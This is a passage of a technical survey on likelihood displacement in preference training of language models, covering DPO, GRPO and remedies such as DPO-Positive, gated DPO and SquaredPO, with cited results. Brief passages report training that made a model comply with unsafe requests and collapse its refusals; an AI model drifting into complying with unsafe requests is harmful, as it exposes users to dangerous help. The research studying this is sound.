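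Five of the six models solved fewer of the 500 test problems within five attempts after SFT and DPO than after SFT alone, and the sixth solved the same number. Most of the differences were small. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, for example, went from 27.0% to 25.8%, a difference of six problems. But DPO without SFT improved on the original model in five of six cases.

The share of correct programs that were also efficient rose for five of the six models when DPO followed SFT, such as from 85.9% to 90.4% for Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B. This is consistent with useful extrapolation, but in a smaller preliminary experiment by Yin and colleagues, the faster programs lost probability under DPO, like everything else they tracked. Either the models produced efficient programs other than the tracked ones, or the gain has another cause.

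*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) reports that Pollanen varied $\beta$ when training Llama models and found that larger margins went with worse performance on logic tasks, with a correlation of −0.91. Because $\beta$ changes many aspects of training at once, this does not establish that lost probability caused the worse performance.

### Models that read images

In a model that answers questions about pictures, probability may move from what the picture shows to what the text makes plausible. The model might report a fork that isn't in the picture because forks are usually found beside plates. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that displacement causes such errors. They attribute the displacement to correct words about the image that appear in both the preferred and rejected descriptions.

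The ACPO paper reports results for two InternVL3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, trained on about 320,000 preference pairs. On POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not in an image, DPO lowered the larger model's score from 88.48 to 86.89 and the smaller model's from 88.80 to 86.85. ACPO, an alternative loss that weakens the push against the rejected response once the margin is large enough, raised the scores to 89.22 and 89.32, respectively.

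Only some abilities declined under DPO. The larger model's score for following instructions rose from 0.480 to 0.500, and its score for reading English text in images rose from 0.456 to 0.479.

The link to displacement is also less direct than the paper implies. Under DPO, the implicit reward of the preferred responses rose at first and then declined, ending near +2. With $\beta=0.1$, that is a gain of about 20 units of log-probability over the whole run, so it is not displacement by the formal definition, although the preferred responses did lose probability later in the run. IPO barely changed the preferred responses' reward, yet its POPE score for the larger model was 88.71, slightly above the starting point, so avoiding the damage did not require a large rise in their probability.

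Huang and colleagues also found that the ACPO model gave image tokens 4.66 percent more attention on average than the DPO model during generation, and the gap grew in long answers. This supports the claim that DPO weakened the use of visual evidence. Other researchers cannot repeat the experiment exactly because the preference data are proprietary.

### Tasks that the pairs do not cover

Keeping the preferred response likely does not guarantee that other behaviour stays intact. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs about company filings, with a DPO loss that used the average log-probability per token and included an SFT term. The preferred responses kept almost exactly the probability they had at the start, and more than 96% of the growth in the margin came from pushing the rejected ones down. Yuan then tested three tasks, with 160 questions each and eight repeated runs:

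| Task | In the preference pairs? | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in log-probability of correct answers, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three facts from a filing | No | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| Writing a structured call to a software tool | Yes | −3.52 | −1.04 |
| Sorting a question into one of five categories | No | −30 | −1.47 |

Two of the tasks were missing from the preference pairs, and performance fell sharply on only one of them. Yuan suggests that the sorting task was vulnerable because its answer is a bare label, while most preferred responses in the data were long analyses. Three tasks are too few to confirm this. There was also no run without the SFT term, so the damage could come from lowering the probability of rejected responses, from training the model towards long answers, or from both.

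Partway through training, accuracy on the extraction task appeared to fall to 61.6% under exact-match scoring. Most of the apparent errors were changes in notation, such as "1" in place of "Item 1", and a scoring rule that accepted both gave 98.8%. The drop in accuracy on the sorting task, however, was real. The log-probabilities of the correct answers also fell furthest on that task, even though the probability of the preferred responses had stayed flat.

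## Does training on the model's own samples prevent it?

Training on the model's own samples reduces one cause of displacement but not others. Very unlikely rejected responses become rare, which weakens the squeezing effect. But two samples from the same model can be so alike that lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. Researchers have measured this even in reinforcement learning, where the model generates new responses throughout training.

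### How sampling weakens the squeezing effect

Training on off-policy data can push down the same unlikely token on every pass, and squeezing is strongest for such tokens. With on-policy data, the model has to sample a token before training can push it down. In the earlier example, four tokens had probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. The model samples the fourth token an average of once in 100 draws, and the average probability of a sampled token is 0.54.

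Suppose training pushed down every sampled token. The score of the fourth token would fall by 0.99 in 1% of samples and rise by 0.01 in the other 99%, so the changes would cancel on average. The same holds for every other token. Under on-policy sampling, a systematic change must therefore come from a difference between the samples that training pushes up and those it pushes down. The changes cancel only on average and for small steps. A long response usually contains a few unlikely tokens even when the model wrote it, and a single batch can push these down hard.

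Fresh samples can also expose a bad response that has gained probability. If the response has reached a probability of 0.3, there is a 94% chance that at least one of eight new samples will contain it. At a probability of 0.01, the chance is 8%.

### Fixed samples and similar samples

The term "on-policy" covers two procedures. In one, the model generates its responses before training begins, and DPO trains on that fixed set. In the other, called online training, the model generates new responses every few updates, and a person, a program or another model scores them. Only online training can show which responses gained the probability that the preferred responses lost, because it samples from the model as it changes.

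In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, the models had written both responses in every pair of a fixed training set, yet refusals still collapsed. Sampling from the model makes an unusually long score vector for the rejected response less likely, but it can also make the two responses' score vectors more similar, for example when a model that usually refuses writes two refusals. Whether the preferred response loses probability depends on both the lengths of the score vectors and their similarity.

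### A theorem about sampling quality

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) analysed how the source of the responses affects a single DPO step. Let $P(y)$ be the true probability that a response $y$ is preferred to another response drawn from the data, and let $P_\theta(y)$ be the same probability as implied by the current policy's implicit rewards. According to their theorem, the step raises the probability of $y$ if $P(y)>P_\theta(y)$ and lowers it if $P(y)<P_\theta(y)$.

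The rule follows from the DPO gradient. When $y$ wins a comparison, the loss pushes it up with a strength proportional to $1-P_\theta$. When it loses, the loss pushes it down with a strength proportional to $P_\theta$. The average push is

$$P(1-P_\theta)-(1-P)P_\theta=P-P_\theta.$$

At the start of training, all implicit rewards are zero, so $P_\theta$, the policy's implied probability that a response wins a comparison, is 0.5. A response that wins 70% of its comparisons therefore gets a net push of 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2. If the policy later implies an 80% chance of winning, the push becomes 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1. The size of the change also depends on how often the response appears in the data.

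How often a response wins depends as much on the responses it is compared with as on its own reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with a reward of 1 beats one with a reward of 0 about 73% of the time, but it beats one with a reward of 3 only 12% of the time. As the sampled responses improve, an ordinary response should lose probability even if it won a comparison earlier.

The theorem leaves out the gradients that responses share, which matters for displacement. A preferred response that appears in only one pair of a finite dataset has a recorded win rate of 100%, so the theorem always predicts that its probability will rise. Kim and colleagues did see a rise when they took one step on a single pair, but when they took a step on many pairs together, many of the preferred responses became less likely. They attribute this partly to similarity in meaning between responses.

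They also proved that online DPO converges in a toy model where each response is a single number and each round reaches the exact optimum. With $\beta=1$ and an initial variance of 1, 1/3 of the original error remains after one round and 1/21 after ten. The proof assumes that every possible response has some chance of appearing in the data, which no real dataset can guarantee.

One test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and replaced the preferred responses in UltraFeedback with the best of several samples from the model, as judged by a reward model. The resulting model won 52.7% of comparisons with one trained on the original pairs. After a second round of sampling and training, it won 58.6%. The improvement may come from better preferred responses, the extra training or both. Win rates also don't show whether the probability of the preferred responses fell.

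### GRPO scores new answers as training proceeds

Online sampling is standard in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks whether each answer is correct. One widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages:

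$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. A positive advantage pushes the tokens up, and a negative one pushes them down.

Suppose correct answers earn a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. If six are correct, the values are +0.58 and −1.73. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. GRPO also clips its updates, so it stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved by a set fraction, often 20%, since the batch was sampled.

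GRPO combines positive and negative gradients, as DPO does, so a correct answer can lose probability for the same reason. If all eight score vectors in the group with six correct answers have length 1, and every two of them have a cosine of 0.8, the log-probability of a correct answer rises at a rate of 0.12. If the two incorrect answers instead have score vectors of length 1.5, it falls at a rate of 1.27.

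Unlike offline DPO, GRPO can counteract a harmful change after it happens, because it samples new answers from the model during training. In the earlier example, the model ended up complying with an unsafe request two-thirds of the time while its DPO loss improved. In a new group of eight answers, about five would comply. If the scoring program rewarded refusals, those five would each get an advantage of −0.77 and the three refusals +1.29, so the next update would work against the change. Offline DPO would keep training on the original pair and never sample the compliant answer. However, GRPO's correction depends on the accuracy of the scoring program, and it misses behaviour too rare to appear in the samples.

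### Lazy likelihood displacement

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, a paper for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, tested whether GRPO has the same problem. They define lazy likelihood displacement (LLD) for a question $x$ and a correct answer $y^+$. It occurs when training improves the objective but

$$\ln\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{fin}}}(y^+\mid x)<\ln\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{init}}}(y^+\mid x)+\epsilon,$$

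where $\epsilon$ is zero or a small positive number. Unlike the definition for DPO, this one also covers correct answers that become only slightly more likely.

In one experiment, researchers sampled eight answers to each of a set of math questions and kept the questions with both correct and incorrect answers. For each question, they reset the model, applied one GRPO update and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the average log-probability fell for a significant share of questions. With two small Qwen2.5 models, it barely changed for many questions.

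They then repeated the test without the negative advantages. The probability of the correct answers rose much more, several times as much on many of the questions where it had barely changed before. On some questions, though, it rose less than under full GRPO, so the negative gradients had helped there. In a full training run of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, removing the negative advantages lowered average accuracy on five math benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%.

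The measurements show that GRPO's negative gradients can limit how much a single update raises the probability of correct answers. They do not show that these answers end up less likely after a whole run, because updates from later groups can correct an earlier one.

### Correct steps inside wrong answers

The questions with the smallest gains often had incorrect answers that were nearly right. In one incorrect answer to a question about how many primes below 30 are odd, the model listed the primes correctly but left 29 out of its list of odd numbers, and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalised every token in that answer equally, including those in the correct steps. In another case, the model gave the right answer in the wrong format.

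Deng and colleagues extended the theorem behind the CHES score to groups of answers. Penalizing a token in an incorrect answer lowers the probability of the correct answers more when the token's hidden embedding and prediction error resemble those of tokens in the correct answers. Of the ten questions that scored highest on a measure based on this theorem, five or six, depending on the model, were also among the ten whose correct answers gained the least probability, compared with about two for a random ranking.

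Their remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), applies the same idea to individual tokens. For the token at position $k'$ of an incorrect answer, it computes

$$s_{k'}=\sum_i\sum_k\alpha_{k,k'}\;h_{i,k}\cdot h_{k'},$$

where the sums run over all positions $k$ in all correct answers $i$, $h$ is a hidden embedding, and $\alpha_{k,k'}$ measures the similarity of the two prediction errors. If the score exceeds a threshold, NTHR reduces the token's penalty. The threshold comes from how strongly the correct answers influence one another. In the question about primes, high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

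In the one-update test, removing the penalty on these tokens increased the gain of correct answers on every question. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped much less. Full training runs gave these average accuracies on the five math benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
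| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |

The gains are consistent but small, and some come from very few questions. For the 3B model, NTHR raised the score on the AMC benchmark from 35.0% to 47.5%, which is five more correct answers out of 40. This accounts for the whole rise in the model's average score, because the changes on the other four benchmarks nearly cancel out.

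Later methods build on the same diagnosis. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) also scores the tokens in correct answers, and *ResRL* (2026) weakens the penalty on features that incorrect answers share with correct ones.

### A longer run that ends in collapse

The clearest evidence of a lasting fall in the probability of correct responses under GRPO comes from models that use a search engine. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracked this probability through whole training runs. It stayed level at first, then fell slowly from about step 60 to step 120, while the reward rose through both phases. Then the probability dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large and training collapsed. Ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps on all four Qwen2.5 models tested.

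Steps shared by correct and incorrect responses were again part of the cause. By training step 140, about 60% of the incorrect responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response, and GRPO penalised these good searches along with the wrong final answers. The retrieved text also made the model's next words less likely, because the model had not written that text itself.

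During the collapse, next-token probabilities became more spread out, unlike in squeezing, and the model began to produce random tokens. When the researchers added a penalty for lowering the probability of correct responses, training remained stable. With the penalty, the 3B instruction-tuned model averaged 0.441 on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 0.336 for the best GRPO checkpoint before collapse. These results suggest that the falling probability helped cause the collapse, although a penalty that limits how much the model changes could also stabilise training in other ways.

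### Training on wrong answers alone

If negative gradients were harmful in themselves, training on nothing else should ruin a model. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found that it can work well. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its correct answers alone or on its incorrect answers alone, and measured the share of problems it solved within a given number of attempts:

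| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |

The score for one attempt estimates the total probability of all correct answers, averaged over the problems. On MATH it rose by 12.5 points although training never directly raised the probability of a correct answer, so much of the probability taken from other answers must have gone to correct ones. This method works when the model's likely alternatives are good, because they gain the most when another answer's probability is lowered. Performance declined after several hundred updates, but also training on the correct answers, at a tenth of their usual weight, prevented this.

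Other models did worse when trained on incorrect answers alone. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen3-8B-Base eventually produced garbled text. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that this training works where a model is already strong, as Qwen is in mathematics, but that training on correct answers alone does better on logic tasks where the model is weak.

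The 2026 studies confirm that negative gradients are powerful and can destabilise training, but they also weaken the case for removing them. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) found that the part of the gradient from incorrect answers was closer in direction to the full update (28 degrees away) than the part from correct answers (40.5 degrees).

*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separated negative updates by token probability while training SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on math problems. When the updates pushed down only likely tokens, probability spread over many alternatives until the output became random. Pushing down only unlikely tokens often helped at first, but later made the output repetitive and overconfident, as the squeezing account predicts. Training on the model's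 own samples therefore makes squeezing rarer but does not eliminate it.

They also found that a version of GRPO that updates only on above-average answers matched or beat standard GRPO across three model families. Its advantage was clearest where standard training collapsed. This conflicts with the 1.3-point loss that Deng, Ren and colleagues saw when they removed negative advantages. The two studies used different models and weighted the answers differently, so neither settles whether negative gradients are worth keeping.

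A uniform penalty has too little effect on mistakes the model is confident in. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) examines questions on which every sampled answer is wrong. If the model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.999, the penalty lowers that token's score by only 0.001 times the step size.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies programming tasks with incomplete tests. A program that fails such a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes may be wrong too. The paper's method lowers the probability of only the failing programs, and does so less strongly when few programs in the group pass. If none pass, it makes no update, because failures alone do not indicate where the probability should go. On the CodeContests benchmark, the method raised the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved within 512 attempts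 from 51.1% to 67.0%, while GRPO lowered it to 48.5%. With a single attempt, the method raised the share only from 25.0% to 26.9%, while GRPO raised it to 37.2%.

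## What keeps the preferred response from losing probability?

Most remedies keep the preference pairs and change how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each response. In the notation of the gradient analysis, a loss raises the preferred response's log-probability with weight $d_w$ and lowers the rejected one's with weight $d_l$. In DPO, the two weights are always equal. A remedy can increase $d_w$, decrease $d_l$, or change the penalty, the optimiser or the data. Several remedies have improved the log-probabilities without improving the model's answers.

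### Adding an SFT term

One widely used remedy adds the SFT loss on the preferred response. SLiC-HF, a preference loss from 2023, already had a similar term, and Pang and colleagues added one to the DPO loss in their math experiments of 2024:

$$-\log\sigma(m)-\frac{\lambda}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x),$$

where $m$ is the difference between the two implicit rewards, $|y^+|$ the number of tokens in the preferred response, and $\lambda$ the weight of the new term. This term depends on the level of the preferred response's probability, which the margin ignores. With it, Llama-2-70B-chat solved 73.1% of the test problems after one round of training, compared with 61.8% under plain DPO, and the correct solutions became more likely. Meta later used a term of this kind, with a weight of 0.2, to train Llama 3.1.

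The SFT term adds a constant, $\lambda/|y^+|$, to $d_w$. For a response of 100 tokens, with $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the weights on the preferred and rejected responses start at 0.06 and 0.05, a ratio of 1.2. As the margin grows, DPO's weight shrinks but the constant does not, so the ratio reaches 3.1 at $m=3$. In the earlier example, with score vectors of lengths 1 and 1.5 and a cosine of 0.8, the preferred response rises while the rejected one falls only if the ratio is between 1.2 and 1.875. The SFT term is therefore barely strong enough at first to keep the preferred response from losing probability, and later both responses gain probability. Chen, Wu and colleagues observed this upward drift in CPO, a loss that combines an SFT term with a DPO-like term and has no reference model.

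An SFT term penalizes displacement but doesn't rule it out. In the 20-token example from the start of the report, the log-probabilities began at −40 and −42. With $\lambda=1$, the total loss is 2.69 before training. It is 2.15 if only the rejected response falls, and 2.65 if both fall to −50 and −70, so displacement still lowers the loss slightly. Fully minimizing the loss, by contrast, would give the preferred response a probability of one, assuming one pair per prompt and a fully flexible model. That suits a correct proof better than an open question, where the best answer may be missing from the data.

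### DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues proposed a penalty in 2024 that applies only when the preferred response drops below its reference probability. Their loss, DPO-Positive, is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_\theta(y^+)-\Delta_\theta(y^-)-\lambda\max(0,-\Delta_\theta(y^+))\big]\Big),$$

where $\Delta_\theta(y)$ is again the change in log-probability relative to the reference model. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=5$, the loss is 0.15 if the preferred response stays at −40 and the rejected one falls to −60. If they end at −50 and −70, which DPO scores equally well, the loss is 3.24.

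Because the penalty is part of the margin, a larger fall in the rejected response's probability can cancel it. If the rejected response drops to −120 while the preferred one stays at −50, the loss is back at 0.15. The penalty has no effect at the start of training, when the preferred response is at its reference level, so the first step is the same as DPO's. Once the preferred response falls below that level, the ratio $d_w/d_l$ jumps from 1 to $1+\lambda$ and training raises the preferred response's probability again.

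Pal and colleagues used this loss to train Smaug-72B, the first open model to average more than 80% on Hugging Face's leaderboard. That score does not show how much the penalty helped, because the data and the strong starting model may also have raised it.

### Restoring the missing comparisons

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the problem to a part of the DPO loss that normally stays hidden. For a single pair, one can rewrite the loss as

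$$-\log\sigma(m)=-\frac m2+\log\cosh\frac m2+\log 2.$$

The first term pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down with constant strength. The second term is lowest at $m=0$, so it penalizes any change in the gap. Swapping the two responses leaves the second term unchanged, so computing it does not require a preference label.

In the ideal version of DPO, which compares all possible responses, this second term is a regulariser that equals zero only when the policy matches the reference model. Ordinary DPO computes it only on the labelled pair, so it does not penalise an equal fall in both log-probabilities. Since the regulariser needs no labels, one could extend it to freshly sampled responses, but Guo and colleagues estimate that sampling takes 10 to 100 times as long as training.

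Their method, PRO, groups all responses outside the data into one "hyper response". Computing its probability requires no sampling, because it is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. In the earlier example, two policies had equal DPO loss, but policy A gave the preferred response a probability of 0.48 and policy B gave it 0.024. Comparing each labelled response with "everything else" adds 0.58 to the regulariser for policy A and 3.24 for policy B, before any weighting.

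Guo and colleagues prove that the optimal policy under the full regulariser multiplies the reference probability of every response outside the data by the same factor $C$, assuming that an optimum exists and that the policy is fully flexible. Responses that won more often than they lost get a larger factor, and those that lost more often get a smaller one. The average of these factors, weighted by the reference probabilities, must be one. With a single pair per prompt, the preferred response has the largest factor, so it must end up more likely than under the reference model.

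The optimum exists only if the regulariser has enough weight, so developers have another setting to choose. PRO performed as well as DPO or better in tests with preference pairs. It also works with good-or-bad labels, and it did about as well with 100 bad examples for every good one as with equal numbers.

### Weakening the push on the rejected response

DPO-Shift, the method of Yang and colleagues, multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

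$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y^+)-f\,\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y^-)\big).$$

The ratio $d_w/d_l$ becomes $1/f$, so $f=0.75$ gives 1.33. Yang and colleagues prove that if the two score vectors have a positive inner product, one such step leaves the preferred response more likely than a DPO step would. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs with a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B. The same change usually slows the growth of the margin. Setting $f=1.05$, which puts the ratio below 1, soon made Llama 3-8B produce unreadable text.

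With $f=0.95$, perplexity on held-out preferred responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO, so a typical token was about four times as likely. MT-Bench scores did not improve, however. The same setting scored 6.44 against DPO's 6.51 for Llama 3-8B, and both methods scored 6.875 for Qwen 2-7B. Of 16 fixed or changing values of $f$, seven beat DPO with Llama and three with Qwen. Yang and colleagues also report more wins over DPO when an AI judge compared answers directly, but they asked the judge to consider how close each answer was to the dataset's preferred response, which favours a method that keeps that response likely.

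A single value of $f$ applies equally to all pairs. *MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with the gap between the two responses' reward-model scores, scaled to between 0 and 1. When the scores are nearly equal, training barely pushes against the rejected response. This method requires a reward model, which DPO was meant to avoid.

In one example, two correct solutions to a problem about printing 200 pages have scores of 0.95 and 0.91. DPO lowered the preferred solution's log-probability from −14.3 to −121.5, while MaPPO raised it to −10.4. The rejected solution's log-probability still fell from −43.4 to −321.1 under MaPPO. The score gap of 0.04 reduces the factor on the rejected side to 4% of its usual value, so most of that fall probably came from training on other pairs. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B-Instruct won 30.6% of comparisons after MaPPO and 18.2%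 after DPO.

### A gate for unlikely responses

*Gradient-Gated DPO* targets the squeezing effect, which is strongest when training pushes down a response that is already unlikely. The method multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate

$$g=\frac{1}{1+e^{-50\,(s-0.1)}},$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. At $s=0.3$ the gate is almost exactly 1, and the loss is ordinary DPO. At $s=0.05$ it is 0.08, so $d_w$ is about 13 times $d_l$ and the step resembles SFT on the preferred response. The gate also keeps the fall of the rejected response from satisfying the loss on its own, so the upward push on the preferred response lasts longer.

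The paper compares several remedies on Pythia-410M, trained on Anthropic's HH data. The figures are changes in average log-probability from the SFT model:

| Method | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 | +14.5 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | −12.2 | −20.3 | +8.9 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | −25.1 | +14.8 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −7.8 | +8.5 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −3.0 | +7.8 |
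| Gated DPO | +1.2 | −1.4 | +8.5 |

Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls each implicit reward towards a fixed target, and it does nearly as well as the gate. Even IPO, which targets a finite margin, removes most of the fall in the preferred response's probability. DPO-Shift does not limit the margin and hardly helps here. Limiting how far the margin grows may therefore account for much of the benefit.

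With gating, the probability of preferred responses rose for all four models tested, on both HH and UltraFeedback. The evidence on answer quality is limited. AI judges preferred the gated models in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts, and the paper reports no results on standard chat benchmarks.

### Density-ratio losses

The DIL and DDRO losses, which score each response separately, reduce the downward push automatically as the rejected response becomes less likely. Chen, Wu and colleagues list their weights, from which one can recover the losses. One version of DIL is, up to a constant,

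$$-\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)+\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

The first term is the SFT loss. The second lowers the probability of the rejected response, with a weight equal to the ratio of that response's current probability to its initial one. This weight starts at 1, drops to 0.37 when the response's log-probability has fallen by 1, and is below 0.01 when it has fallen by 5. By then, training is almost entirely SFT on the preferred response.

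DDRO has the same SFT term but weights the rejected response differently, by $t/(2-t)$, where $t$ is that response's probability ratio. This weight grows without limit as $t$ approaches 2. Doubling a response's probability raises its log-probability by only 0.69, which is little for a long response, so a small accidental rise can produce a very large update.

Separate scoring did not reliably protect the model. Chen, Wu and colleagues found that DDRO failed to preserve the preferred response's probability on Pythia-2.8B. On Mistral-7B, the DDRO model solved none of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. But on Qwen2.5-7B, DDRO averaged 45.3 across six benchmarks, compared with 44.8 for DPO and 43.7 for the version of DIL that matches an NCE classifier.

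### The disentanglement band and reward calibration

With the gradient formulas, one can also calculate the right balance of weights instead of choosing it by trial and error. Setting the preferred response's rate of change to zero gives the lower end of the range of ratios stated earlier, $\rho\,\|s_l\|/\|s_w\|$, where $\rho$ is the cosine of the two score vectors. Setting the rejected response's rate to zero gives the upper end, $\|s_l\|/(\rho\,\|s_w\|)$. Chen, Wu and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band in their ICML 2026 paper.

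On a logarithmic scale, the centre of the band is $\|s_l\|/\|s_w\|$. At that ratio, the two weighted score vectors have equal length, so a small step on the pair cannot lower the preferred response's probability, whatever the cosine between them. If $\|s_w\| = 1$ and $\|s_l\| = 1.5$, the centre is 1.5.

Reward calibration moves the ratio to this centre. It divides the target ratio by the current one and takes the square root, then multiplies $d_w$ by the result and divides $d_l$ by it. For DPO in this example, the factor is $\sqrt{1.5}$, or 1.22. The preferred response then rises at a rate of 0.24 instead of falling at 0.20, and the rejected one falls at 0.37 instead of 1.05. In practice, the method estimates the lengths from the output layer alone and smooths the ratio over many steps, so the guarantee for a single pair becomes an approximate tendency. With calibration, training Mistral-7B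 took 11.4 hours instead of 11.

Calibration made trajectories inside the band more common for several losses and model sizes. Its effect on average benchmark scores depended on how well the original run had gone:

| Model and loss | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 24.3 | 36.4 |
| Mistral-7B, DDRO | 16.5 | 36.3 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 44.8 | 45.3 |
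| Qwen2.5-7B, DDRO | 45.3 | 45.2 |

(SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and no reference model.)

The 12-point gain for DPO on Mistral-7B is hard to interpret. The uncalibrated DPO and DDRO models have identical scores on three of the six tests, including 22.7% on ARC, a set of mostly four-choice science questions on which guessing would score about 25%. One would expect such scores from a broken model, but the DPO model's GSM8K score of 37.6% was normal. Calibration hardly changed the scores in runs that had already gone well.

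### A penalty that does not reward a fall

SquaredPO changes the KL penalty from which DPO is derived. For a response with $t$ times its reference probability, that penalty is proportional to $t\log t$, which is lowest at a value of $t$ below 1. If the penalty covers only the preferred and rejected responses, lowering the probability of both can therefore reduce it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* replaces $t\log t$ with other functions $f(t)$ that meet two conditions. First, the slope $f'(t)$ must go to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero, so that the optimum gives every response some probability and a DPO-like loss can still be derived. Second, $f$ must be lowest at $t=1$ or higher.

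SquaredPO uses $f(t)=\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which meets both conditions. In the loss, the implicit reward $\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y)$ becomes

$$\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y)\,e^{-\Delta_\theta(y)}.$$

The paper describes this as DPO with a $\beta$ that adapts to each response. If a response's probability halves, its effective $\beta$ doubles.

The formula also implies that training on a pair stops early. With $\beta=0.01$, the loss falls to about 0.0006 once the rejected response has dropped by 5 units of log-probability, if the preferred one has not moved. Under DPO, the rejected response would have to drop by about 740 units to reach the same loss. The modified reward also peaks at $\Delta_\theta=1$, so the loss stops raising the preferred response once it is 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model. Both responses can still lose probability, since the loss is only 0.002 when the preferred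 one drops by 5 units and the rejected one by 5.5. The paper proves that its second condition is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

In the experiment on Reddit summaries, GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries with those of the starting model. The table gives the trained model's win rate:

| Passes over the data | SquaredPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
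| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

Preferred summaries lost much less probability under SquaredPO. Of those whose probability fell in the first pass, 4.2% kept losing probability in every later pass, compared with 99.6% under DPO. SquaredPO avoided the damage from long training, but its summaries were never much better than the starting model's. After one pass, the two methods scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2 (29.2% and 29.6%) and MT-Bench (7.92 and 7.93). The researchers used standard DPO settings for both, so tuning might improve SquaredPO.

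### Changing the optimiser

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the DPO loss but changes where each training step computes the gradient. Sharpness-aware minimisation first shifts the parameters a small distance in the direction that increases the loss most, then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original parameters. This favours regions where the loss changes gently.

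The analysis uses the same simplified setting as the squeezing effect, a single prediction with a fixed hidden embedding. When training pushes a token down, the gap between the model's probabilities and that token grows fastest in directions of high curvature, where the slope of the loss changes quickly. An ordinary step multiplies the gap in a direction with curvature $\kappa$ by $1+\eta\mu\kappa$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\mu$ is the squared length of the embedding. The modified step replaces $\kappa$ with $\kappa-\rho\kappa^2$, where $\rho$ is the rescaled size of the shift. With $\rho=0.4$, the gap's growth slows by 20% at a curvature of 0.5 and by 4% at 0.1. For small enough steps, the most likely other token then gains no more probability than it would under an ordinary step.

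Shifting all parameters would nearly double the training time, so Luo and colleagues shift only the output layer, which adds 2–3%. With GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, preferred responses gained probability during training, and the model's most likely outputs stopped gaining probability. With the best setting, Pythia's win rate against the SFT model rose from 84.2% under DPO to 89.6% on Reddit summaries, and from 70.5% to 72.3% on HH. A shift 100 times larger did worse than plain DPO on both datasets.

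Luo and colleagues also repeated the refusal experiment on SORRY-Bench with Gemma-2B-IT:

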